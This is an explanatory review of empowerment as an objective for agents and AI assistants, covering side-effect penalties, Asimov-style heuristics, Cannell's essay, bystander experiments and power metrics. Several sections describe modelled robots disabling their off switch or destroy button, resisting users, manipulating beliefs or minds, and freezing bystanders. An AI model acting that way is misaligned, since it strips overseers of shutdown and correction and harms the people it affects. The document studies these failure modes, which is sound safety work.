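*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulates how such agents behave over time. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise in the channel from its own actions to its own sensor. An algorithm updates the agents' action distributions in turn until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent's empowerment. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing for the moment. To make the calculation feasible, the paper approximates each action's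 effects as small and linear.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each pendulum had its own motor and sensed only its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each usually had less empowerment there than a dominant pendulum had alone. Neither agent had a goal concerning the other, and the stronger one dominated because that gave it more control over its own angle.

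The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, they soon all headed in one direction and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. No agent dominated the flock. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 simulation by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents maximised the number of different views they might see and formed a single, aligned flock. So agents with similar drives can form very different groups, depending on what they sense.

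Shah and colleagues also had one pendulum maximise the other's empowerment. The pendulum that received help reached the top, even though its motors were too weak to lift it when each pendulum maximised its own empowerment. This change of objective raises separate questions when the other agent is a person.

### Ties and short horizons

One reply is to use empowerment only to break ties between actions that serve the task equally well. This prevents the robot from neglecting its work to guard the switch. But suppose its task is to light the third lamp once, and it finishes before the technician arrives. Neither disabling the switch nor being shut down would now affect the task, so empowerment breaks the tie and the robot disables the switch.

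Another reply is to shorten the robot's horizon. This works when shutdown is far enough away or when disabling the switch has a large enough drawback, as it did with the broken lamp. It fails when the technician is already reaching for the switch, because even a robot with a horizon of one step will then disable it. A short horizon also makes the robot less prepared for anything beyond it.

### Penalising changes in ability

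A more direct remedy is to penalise the agent for changing what it is able to achieve. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that compares the agent's current state, c, with a baseline state, b, such as the one that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

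Here R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain and immediate). The agent is penalized only for losses. If it breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so it receives a penalty. The penalty is larger if it breaks a hundred vases.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states and penalise gains as well as losses. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent this reward:

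R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect for an extra goal i after taking action a. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

The off switch shows why a designer might penalise an agent for becoming more capable. Just before the technician presses the switch, the robot can reach only the state "off" if it does nothing. If it disables the switch, it can reach four lamp states but not "off". Suppose the penalty is averaged over these five states and ignores the time needed to reach them. A penalty for losses alone is then 1/5, because the robot has lost only the ability to be off. A penalty for all changes is 1, because the robot has also gained the four lamp states.

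Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling a switch that would otherwise end the run within two steps. The agent using the full method left the switch alone. A standard learning agent disabled it, as did agents using relative reachability or a version of the full method that penalised only losses. The full method also avoided harmful side effects in four other grid worlds, even though its extra goals were random. The method worked with as few as five random goals, which suggests that the ability to pursue one goal often goes together with the ability to pursue others.

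An agent using a simpler version, which compared actions only one step ahead, disabled the switch. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now counts as a small change. In an example with a single extra goal of staying on, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1 / (1 − γ), or 250 at the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. The full method corrects this by comparing the outcomes after the agent does nothing for several more steps.

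The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares everything with the starting state will take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent tasked with saving a vase from the belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. But a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel receives no penalty on that baseline for spilling coffee in the car.

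Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising losses of empowerment instead, and found that this would miss some damage. If an agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase in its place, it might still be able to reach as many outcomes as before, so its empowerment would not change. They also expect an agent that maximises empowerment to avoid irreversible side effects but interfere with people's actions.

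Someone still has to choose the weight λ. In the grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the run and removed all its other abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method offers no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety and no guarantee of how often the agent will violate that level. The agent must also learn the best attainable value for every extra goal, which takes computation.

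Penalising gains also works against the reason for using empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses would. A robot that learns to use a new tool is better prepared, but attainable utility preservation may penalise it for picking the tool up. If a designer combined the penalty with a reward for empowerment, the robot would often gain and lose points for the same increase in ability, and whether it left the switch alone would depend on the relative weights of the reward and the penalty.

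## Making people's influence the goal

If a robot that seeks its own influence is a hazard, a designer can make a person's influence its goal instead. The calculation stays the same, but the channel runs from the person's actions to her later sensor readings. The robot picks whichever action leaves her with the most empowerment. Suppose a person in the room with four lamps can't reach the buttons. The robot has a reason to move the buttons within her reach, because that raises her empowerment from 0 to 2 bits.

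An assistant that empowers people needs only a model of what they can do and perceive, and of how the world responds, so it doesn't have to know what they want. In the best-known alternative, the assistance game, an assistant starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns about it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes such a function exists and that an assistant can identify it, although people's goals change.

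### Three heuristics in place of Asimov's laws

In 1942 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published three laws for fictional robots. A robot may not harm people or let them come to harm, it must obey their orders, and it must protect itself. Each law gives way to the ones before it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, share Asimov's aim but doubt that robots can follow rules in ordinary language, since even lawyers argue over what counts as harm. They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate instead:

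| Quantity | Channel | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors | Prevent harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors | Obey |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Protect itself |

In one simulation, a laser keeps a person from passing but can't damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside her and gets in her way. The robot has a reason to block the laser only when she is close enough to pass it.

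Transfer empowerment keeps the robot where the person can affect it. Without it, a robot that gains nothing from being near her may move away. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see her, so transfer empowerment is high along her lines of sight. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to direct such a robot with gestures. This is a weak kind of obedience, because the measure requires only that the robot respond consistently. A robot that always turned left when she pointed right would score as well as one that turned right, just as swapping the results of two buttons leaves empowerment unchanged.

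### When the heuristics conflict

Making the robot's own empowerment a goal brings back the drive that led it to disable its off switch. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close. Just outside that distance, the person can control whether the robot keeps moving, so transfer empowerment rises. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall there, because any control the person gains over the robot's position is control the robot loses.

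Salge and Polani describe a similar conflict in a dungeon game by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton. A computer-controlled companion avoided the human player because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. It became less inclined to flee once its designers had it assume that the player would not kill it.

Ranking the three quantities in Asimov's order would not settle such conflicts. Some action nearly always raises human empowerment slightly, so the robot would almost never consider the other two. The companion in the game therefore used a weighted sum of all three. When enemies threatened both characters, it saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then rescued the player. Salge and Polani think this may have been in the player's interest, although it breaks Asimov's first law.

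They conjecture, but have not demonstrated, that human empowerment would produce the other two kinds of behaviour by itself if the horizon were long enough, since a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. If they are right, the robot would also have a reason to resist its users whenever it predicted that they would be better off with it running.

Empowerment is also hardest to calculate over a long horizon. Salge and Polani consider their method best suited to immediate interactions, such as keeping out of someone's way. A robot that looked only a few steps ahead would register how environmental laws restrict people now, but not the later damage those laws prevent. Salge and Polani present the heuristics as secondary to a robot's main task and don't claim that they are a complete account of ethical behaviour.

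### What later systems calculate

Most assistants built on this idea have used a substitute for channel capacity. Du and colleagues (2020) used the diversity of the states a person can reach. Like causal entropy, this measure scores the flickering screen higher than the lamps.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) had an assistant maximise the number of states open to another agent, the "leader". Jacob Cannell (2022), in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, notes that this equals empowerment under simplifying assumptions, such as a deterministic world, and describes their tests. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader without information about the leader's rewards. In another test, with a large reward at the end of a tunnel, an assistant with a long planning horizon moved aside to let the leader in, but one with a short horizon blocked the entrance because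 the tunnel offered few options. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than assistants trained by direct supervised learning. Cannell suggests this was because the measure of choice gave them more frequent feedback.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues require that a person be able to reach a wide range of states and that the person's actions strongly influence which of those states comes about. Their algorithm estimates this influence from learned representations, so it can work in settings with too many possible futures to list. In 2025, Ellis and colleagues trained language-model agents with the same aim of empowering their users.

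In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out that Du's and Myers's assistants both maximise effective empowerment, the influence a person exerts through her actual behaviour. This is zero if she always does the same thing. Taken literally, the objective would therefore reward an assistant for making her less predictable. Estimates that assume she acts at random avoid this problem, but they don't reflect how she actually behaves.

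### Cannell's argument

Cannell argues that empowering people is nearly all that a safe AI needs to do. He claims that influence is useful for almost any long-term goal, so an AI that increased our influence would be doing what we want for the long term, whatever our values turned out to be.

He also argues that such an AI is no harder to build than a selfish one. In his view, at least one of these statements must be true:

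- Agents with different goals do not generally converge on seeking empowerment.
- An approximate drive for empowerment is no use to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
- AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
- An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first three and accepts the last. A selfish AGI would have to predict the future, find itself in that future and estimate its own influence there. An altruistic one would do the same for other people. He admits that both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources, so people could not tell from their early behaviour which kind they had built.

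Even if all this shows that an AI could have this objective, it doesn't show that people would be glad of the result. In a long reply posted below the essay, one commenter doubts that training would reliably produce the intended motive, and also doubts that the outcome would be good even if it did.

### Options that people want to give up

A token that its owner can exchange for any one of 64 books gives her 6 bits of empowerment until she spends it, and none afterwards. Suppose an assistant whose goal is to keep her empowerment high can delay her by a day, and assumes that it will leave her alone from tomorrow. It will have the same reason to delay her every day, so she will never get a book. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised this objection with Cannell, saying that an AI that sought to empower someone would want that person to accumulate resources and not spend them. The assistant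 that blocked the tunnel made the same mistake on a small scale.

Cannell replies that saving is better for long-term goals. He suggests discounting future empowerment at the rate people discount the future, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The second suggestion explains the "almost" in his title, but it still requires the designer to infer what people want. It also doesn't cover choices that permanently close off options. Someone who takes a monastic vow or has a child gives up many possible futures as part of a long-term plan.

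Another objection in the long reply is that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. Cannell traces fun, curiosity and status to empowerment, but this may only explain why we evolved these desires. Someone who plays cards for fun has no reason to stop if she learns that games made her ancestors more capable.

The reply then gives the example of an AI that spends Monday brainwashing someone to be more power-hungry, so that she gathers resources more effectively from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for her more effectively by doing the work itself. This makes brainwashing inefficient, but successful brainwashing would still raise her score. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects that an AI would eventually try to alter people's minds if their minds limited their empowerment, and he thinks the changes would probably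 be in their long-term interest.

The objective also depends on whose empowerment counts. Cannell thinks an AI might extend it to animals or aliens, depending on how broadly it recognises agents. He accepts that an AI devoted to a narrow group of existing people might try to end reproduction. The long reply's author has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and takes this as a sign that our concept of empowerment doesn't extend reliably to unusual cases. The same writer warns that someone distressed by another's helplessness may help, look away, or stop regarding the other as someone who matters. Training would have to produce only the first response.

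### What happens to bystanders

An assistant usually serves one person in a place she shares with others. If two people each have a switch for the same staircase light, a robot could give one of them full control by disconnecting the other's switch. Yang and colleagues tested how often an assistant that has learned to help only one person reduces someone else's control.

Each of their environments is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each follow a planned path to a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while the other acted on the user's inferred goal. Neither version's training used the bystander's empowerment.

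Yang and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by giving each possible first move the same probability and measuring how much that move revealed about the person's position three steps later. In the published algorithm, everyone, including the assistant, moves at random after the first step. The score therefore reflects the situation the assistant has created, such as a blocked passage, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander next.

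Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random in the same environment. They say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's discounted total of empowerment over the run is lower than with the random assistant. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities:

| Assistant's abilities | Layouts with disempowerment, empowering assistant | Layouts with disempowerment, goal-inferring assistant |
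|---|---|---|
| Pushes adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range for the empowering assistant is therefore 27% to 56%. The paper's abstract gives 27% to 96% because it combines both objectives. The difference between the objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows.

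The bystander lost influence in different ways. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stopped inside it. When the bystander started out shut in a corner, the assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze people froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

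Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowering assistant had less reason to intervene because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If so, it did better because of how the designers modelled the bystander, not because its objective protects the bystander.

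The paper also proves that an assistant disempowers a bystander overall if it takes actions that help the user and harm the bystander often enough, and the resulting losses exceed the bystander's gains from everything else. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, so most of the support for the paper's argument comes from its experiments.

The study's percentages measure harm relative to an assistant that acts at random. That assistant still moves boxes and, if it can freeze the bystander, sometimes does so by chance, so the rates could be different relative to having no assistant. The published procedure for generating layouts starts the user in a cell with few exits and puts boxes beside it. The grids are therefore useful for finding conflicts over space, but they don't reliably show how common such conflicts are elsewhere. The simulated bystanders also never changed their strategy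 in response to the assistant.

As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward, so someone has to decide how much help the user should give up for the bystander.

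### Adding up people's power

A plain sum can still sacrifice one person if another gains enough. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that makes this harder. They use individual power, which depends on how reliably people could attain their possible goals, and combine everyone's power at a given moment like this:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s)), where the sum is over people

I(s) is one person's individual power in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. Someone with zero bits adds 1 to the sum. As her power grows, her term shrinks towards zero, so further gains for powerful people hardly matter. For two people, with ξ at 1:

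| Power of the two people (bits) | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's P |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 6 | −0.02 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |

If two people have 1 bit of power each and ξ is 1, no increase in one person's power can make up for taking the other's last bit. If ξ is 2, even unlimited gains for three others who start with 1 bit each would not make up for that loss. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

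Each additional person adds to the sum in the formula and so lowers P. One person with 1 bit gives a P of 1, but two people with 1 bit each give a P of zero. A robot that counted only the living would therefore treat a birth as a loss and could treat a death as a gain. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by keeping the set of people fixed, but they expect problems of population ethics in very large settings.

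To compare futures, they turn the P of each moment back into a penalty, add up the penalties over time, and average over what might happen. In the simplest version:

L(s) = −log₂ E[Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × P(sₜ))]

Here t counts steps into the future, γ discounts later steps, and η (eta) sets how strongly the robot avoids periods of low power. Suppose P is 2 at both moments of one two-step future, and 4 and then 0 in another. With η at 1 and no discount, the penalties are 0.5 and about 1.06, so the robot prefers the steady future. Every moment adds a penalty, so a future can also score better by ending sooner. It therefore matters that the modeller compares futures of equal length.

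The robot chooses its actions at random but favours those with higher scores. An extra bit of long-term power makes an action 2^β times as likely, where the designer sets β. Heitzig and Potham recommend this "soft" maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an agent that maximised it fully might push those to harmful extremes.

### The behaviour they predict

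An assistant with this objective should sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose someone gives the wrong order or the wrong reply 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of her goal by 1%. Her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

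Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to make binding commitments. A person who knows how the robot will respond can plan accordingly, so more of her goals are attainable. For similar reasons, they expect it to follow social norms that help people coordinate. If a person's power in bits rises in proportion to her money, the robot should divide money equally between two people.

Its response to being switched off is less reassuring. In the model, a person has more power when the robot is active, and the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless a pause or destruction is too likely or people depend on it too much, so people would find it hardest to pause the robot when they relied on it most. A technician would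 face a disabled button, as with the robot that pursued its own empowerment, although this robot disables the button for the sake of the people it helps rather than to protect itself.

Heitzig and Potham list other side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It might also gain power faster than people do, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they would occur only when they increased people's total power. This reply assumes that the formula captures what matters about power, but their own case for soft maximisation casts doubt on that assumption.

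### What remains untested

These predictions rest on proofs about small models and, for norms and most of the side effects, on informal reasoning. The result on confirmation assumes a robot whose objective counts only power at the present moment, and the result on commitments assumes a perfectly rational person. Heitzig and Potham have not analysed how people's power over one another would change the outcome, and they leave methods for estimating the measure in large environments to later work.

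*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, their August 2025 version, called for tests with real people and independent attempts to make the system fail. A year later, they still listed both as future work.

*Goal Revelation* describes a less ambitious approach, in which an operator monitors people's power in a system that has another objective. The operator would use records of past interactions to compare how often people achieve the goals they pursue with how often they would do so by chance. The difference is a lower bound on how much people's goals influence what happens, and a fall over time could warn the operator that people were losing control.

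## How horizon, sensors and noise change the result

In the tunnel test that Cannell describes, an assistant with a long horizon let the leader in, while one with the same objective but a short horizon blocked the entrance. Every calculation of empowerment requires the modeller to specify the horizon, what the agent senses, how much noise there is and, for continuous movements, how strongly the agent can act. Each of these settings can change not only the scale of the results but also which state has the most empowerment, and therefore which state an agent that seeks empowerment prefers.

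*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines empowerment only for a fixed starting state, horizon and "lens", which is the rule that turns the final state into an outcome. On this definition, a value for an agent's empowerment is ambiguous unless all three are stated.

### How far ahead to look

Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every cell in their 10-by-10 maze at four horizons. The last row of the table follows from the size of the maze, since no two of its 100 cells can be more than 99 moves apart.

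| Horizon (steps) | Lowest empowerment (bits) | Highest empowerment (bits) | Reachable cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 100 |

With a horizon of one step, only the walls of the agent's own cell affect its empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a tiny room could then be as empowered as one in an open field.

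A longer horizon can reverse the empowerment ranking of two positions. In one step, an agent at the centre of a sealed three-by-three room can reach five cells, while an agent in a long corridor one cell wide can reach three. In four steps, each can reach nine. In five steps, the agent in the corridor can reach 11, but the agent in the room can still reach only nine. Both rankings are correct, because the room offers more options for a demand that arrives within three steps and the corridor offers more for one that arrives after five.

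Computing power often determines the horizon, as it did for Mylonas and Moreno-Bote. In 2011, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a shortcut called "impoverished empowerment". It keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends them from where they end. This allows a longer horizon, but the modeller has to choose how many sequences to keep.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, call the horizon the "essential free parameter" of empowerment, but argue that the agent's dynamics can suggest a value. They study linear systems, in which doubling a push doubles its effect. In many such systems, the effect of a push fades with time. A minute after you nudge a swing door, nobody can tell how hard you nudged it. In their simulations, only the recent part of the control signal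 made much difference to the final reading, and for a given amount of power, empowerment peaked at a particular horizon.

The horizon at which empowerment peaks is a reasonable choice, but finding it requires a model of the sensor. In the main model, sensor noise builds up over the whole period, so empowerment falls to zero as the horizon grows. With a perfect sensor, empowerment approaches a finite value instead.

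### The "Tragedy of the Greek Gods"

In the last row of the table, every cell has the same empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". In the myths of the Trojan War, the all-powerful gods intervened through human fighters, whose powers were limited. Salge and colleagues argue that an agent likewise needs some limits on what it can do and sense for empowerment to be useful to it.

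Unlimited sensing flattens the ranking of states, just as unlimited reach does. Suppose the maze agent's sensor also records every action it has taken. Each of the 3,125 five-step sequences then produces a different reading, even if the agent spends all five steps walking into the wall of a dead end. Every cell therefore has the same empowerment, log₂ 3,125 or 11.61 bits, which is the maximum possible with any sensor.

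*Goal Revelation* records the agent's path instead of its actions. On an open grid, this would raise the agent's five-step empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits, because every action sequence traces a different path. Positions in the maze would still differ in empowerment, because walking into a wall leaves the same trace as standing still.

A flat ranking can be correct, because an agent with 100 steps to reach any cell of the maze can get there from any starting cell. But the starting cell still affects how soon the agent arrives, which empowerment with a fixed horizon does not measure. Heitzig and Potham's capability is discounted for delay, so a central cell would still score higher than a dead end.

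### A box the agent can push

To show how sensors matter, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an infinite grid. The agent has the same five actions as in the maze and a horizon of five steps. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor registered the box's position as well as its own. The table gives the range of empowerment across the grid:

| | Fixed box | Pushable box |
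|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks the agent's way, so near it the agent can reach as few as 58 cells instead of 61. Sensing the box doesn't increase empowerment, because the box's position is the same whatever the agent does.

When the agent moves into a cell containing a pushable box, it pushes the box along, so the box never blocks it. If the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment is the same as in an empty grid. If it can sense the box, two routes to the same cell may count as different outcomes because they leave the box in different places.

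Suppose the horizon is two steps and the box is immediately east of the agent. Without sensing the box, the agent has 13 possible outcomes, one for each cell it can reach. Sensing the box adds three more, because the agent can end in three of those cells with the box either moved or unmoved. It can reach the cell diagonally north-east by going east and then north, which pushes the box, or north and then east, which doesn't. The same is true of the cell diagonally south-east. The agent can also end where it began, either by staying put or by pushing the box and stepping back. Sensing the box therefore raises the agent's empowerment from 3.70 bits (13 outcomes) to 4 bits (16 outcomes).

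Salge and colleagues stress that without sensing the box, the agent can still produce all these arrangements but can't tell them apart. An empowerment-seeking agent will therefore approach a pushable box that it can sense, but has no reason to approach one that it can't. With a five-step horizon, though, a box more than five cells away has no effect on the agent's empowerment.

Salge and colleagues suggest that designers could direct an agent by choosing which sensors are used to calculate its empowerment. To make an agent concentrate on moving around, they could use only its location sensor, even if it has others. This is practical, but the choice of sensor then partly determines what the agent pursues, as a goal would.

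Some agents can also affect their own sensing, for example by turning a camera towards the box. *Prediction and Empowerment* treats control over sensing as a separate quantity, "interface empowerment". A robot with no interface empowerment cannot guarantee that it will get a clear view of the box when the box is out of sight. A model that assumes this robot can always sense the box would overstate its control.

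### Noise and resolution

In a grid world, the cells limit how many positions count as different, but continuous positions have no such limit. Suppose an agent can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 and read it back. If it can set and read the dial to one decimal place, it has ten options, or 3.32 bits of empowerment. Each further decimal place adds another 3.32 bits. With perfect control and a perfect sensor, the number of decimal places is unlimited, so the agent's empowerment is infinite.

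A computer simulation gives a finite empowerment value because it has only a limited set of actions to try, but the value isn't useful. The simulated sensor is unrealistically precise, so almost every action sequence gives a slightly different reading. Empowerment is therefore close to the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the agent starts, and again barely distinguishes one starting state from another.

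The simplest remedy is to round positions, but Salge and colleagues show that this can create differences that don't exist. Imagine an agent on a uniform line that can move 0.2 to the left or right, or stay where it is. If the modeller rounds its final position to the nearest whole number, the results depend on where it starts:

| Starting position | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|
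| 1.0 | Always rounds to 1: 0 bits | Rounds to 0, 1 or 2: 1.58 bits |
| 1.5 | Rounds to 1 or 2: 1 bit | Rounds to 1 or 2: 1 bit |

An agent that seeks empowerment would prefer position 1.5 to position 1.0 with a horizon of one step, but would prefer 1.0 with a horizon of three steps, even though it can move equally freely at both. The difference in empowerment would be real only if the agent's own sensor rounded positions, like a counter that changes from 1 to 2 at the halfway point.

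Finer rounding reduces these errors but causes a problem when researchers estimate the probabilities from samples. If most intervals contain at most one sample, each action appears to have a unique result, and the empowerment estimate reaches its maximum in every state.

Adding noise to the model avoids sharp boundaries. Two nearby outcomes become hard to tell apart, and two distant ones remain easy. *C-STEP* (2026), which uses empowerment to train mobile agents, gives a formula for a state described by a single number:

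E(s) = max h(g(s, a)) − ln(ε√(2πe))

Here g(s, a) is the result of action a without noise, h is the continuous version of entropy, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula gives empowerment in nats and applies when the noise is small. Since ε appears only in the last term, which is the same for every state, changing it shifts every state's empowerment equally (halving it adds 1 bit) and doesn't affect their ranking.

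The source of the noise also affects empowerment. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues distinguish sensor noise from noise that disturbs the system as it moves. Suppose a robot's motor jitters, and its movements have three times as much effect in one posture as in another. The more sensitive posture also triples the effect of the jitter, so the robot's intended movements are no easier to distinguish. If jitter were the only noise, both postures would have the same empowerment. Sensor noise doesn't grow with the posture's sensitivity, so when it is present, the more sensitive posture has higher empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore consider it essential to include sensor noise when comparing states.

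### How strongly the agent can act

Noise keeps empowerment finite only if the modeller also limits the strength of the agent's actions. Without that limit, the agent can make its movements as large as it likes and space their results so far apart that noise never causes one to be mistaken for another.

Salge and colleagues describe a model that makes the calculation fast:

S = TA + Z

A is a list of numbers describing the agent's action, and S is the resulting list of sensor readings. The matrix T specifies how much each part of the action changes each reading. Z is random noise with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The limit applies to the power P, which is the average squared size of the actions. Most real systems are not linear, so the model is an approximation that works best for small actions.

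A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the model into separate directions of movement. Each direction has a gain, g, which is how far the reading moves for an action of size 1. If the noise has the same variance N in every direction, empowerment in bits is:

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² Pᵢ / N)

The agent divides its power among the directions, so the Pᵢ must add up to P, the total power. Salge and colleagues print the gain unsquared, but the standard formula squares it because power is a squared quantity. The formula in Shah and colleagues' paper has the same effect as the standard one.

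Water-filling finds the best division of power. Each direction is like a tank with its floor at height N/g², so a direction with a larger gain has a lower floor. The tanks are connected by pipes, and P is the amount of water poured in. Water fills the lowest tank first and spreads to the others as it reaches their floors. The final depth of water in each tank is the power to use in that direction.

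For example, if the noise variance is 1 and the squared gains are 4 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power go to the direction with the larger gain, and the two directions share any further power equally. An agent with 1 unit therefore uses 0.875 in the direction with the larger gain and 0.125 in the other.

### Why a stronger motor can reverse the ranking

Consider a robot arm in two postures, again with a noise variance of 1. When the arm is stretched out, the robot can move its hand in only one direction, with a squared gain of 4. When the arm is bent, the robot can move its hand in two directions, each with a squared gain of 2. Water-filling puts all the power into the stretched arm's one useful direction, and divides it equally between the bent arm's two directions. The results are:

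| Power | Stretched arm, squared gains 4 and 0 | Bent arm, squared gains 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits | log₂ 2 = 1.00 bits |
| 2 | ½ log₂ 9 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| 4 | ½ log₂ 17 = 2.04 bits | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |

A weak robot has more empowerment with its arm stretched, while a strong one has more with its arm bent, because extra power brings diminishing returns in any one direction. The direction with the largest gain matters most when power is scarce, but a second direction becomes more valuable as power increases.

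A better sensor can have the same effect as a stronger motor, because the formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise. If the robot has 1 unit of power and an engineer reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the results match those for 4 units of power in the table, and the bent arm has more empowerment. This is consistent with *C-STEP*, whose formula covers only one direction of movement.

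Salge and colleagues found a reversal like this in their simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, the pendulum has little empowerment when hanging at the bottom, and the greedy rule usually makes it swing up. With a stronger motor, a ridge of high empowerment appears around the bottom, and the pendulum stays there. They explain that an agent with a weak motor has to find a state where small pushes have large effects, while one with a strong motor can reach the positions it needs from the bottom.

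The upright position still has high empowerment at every power level tested. The strong pendulum may therefore stay down partly because the greedy rule keeps it at a local peak in empowerment. An agent that planned further ahead might behave differently.

Tiomkin and colleagues study only weak agents, because one with unlimited force could reach any state of a controllable system without a clever strategy. They limit their pendulum's motor to 1 newton-metre of torque in either direction. Results from such experiments apply to a certain range of motor strengths, so a robot with a stronger motor may behave differently.

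The reversal also depends on how the robot's power is limited. In the arm example, the robot can divide its power freely between the two directions. Suppose instead that each direction has its own motor, which can use at most half the total power. At a total of 1 unit, the stretched arm now has 0.79 bits of empowerment and the bent arm still has 1.00. The bent arm has more empowerment at every level of power, so there is no reversal.

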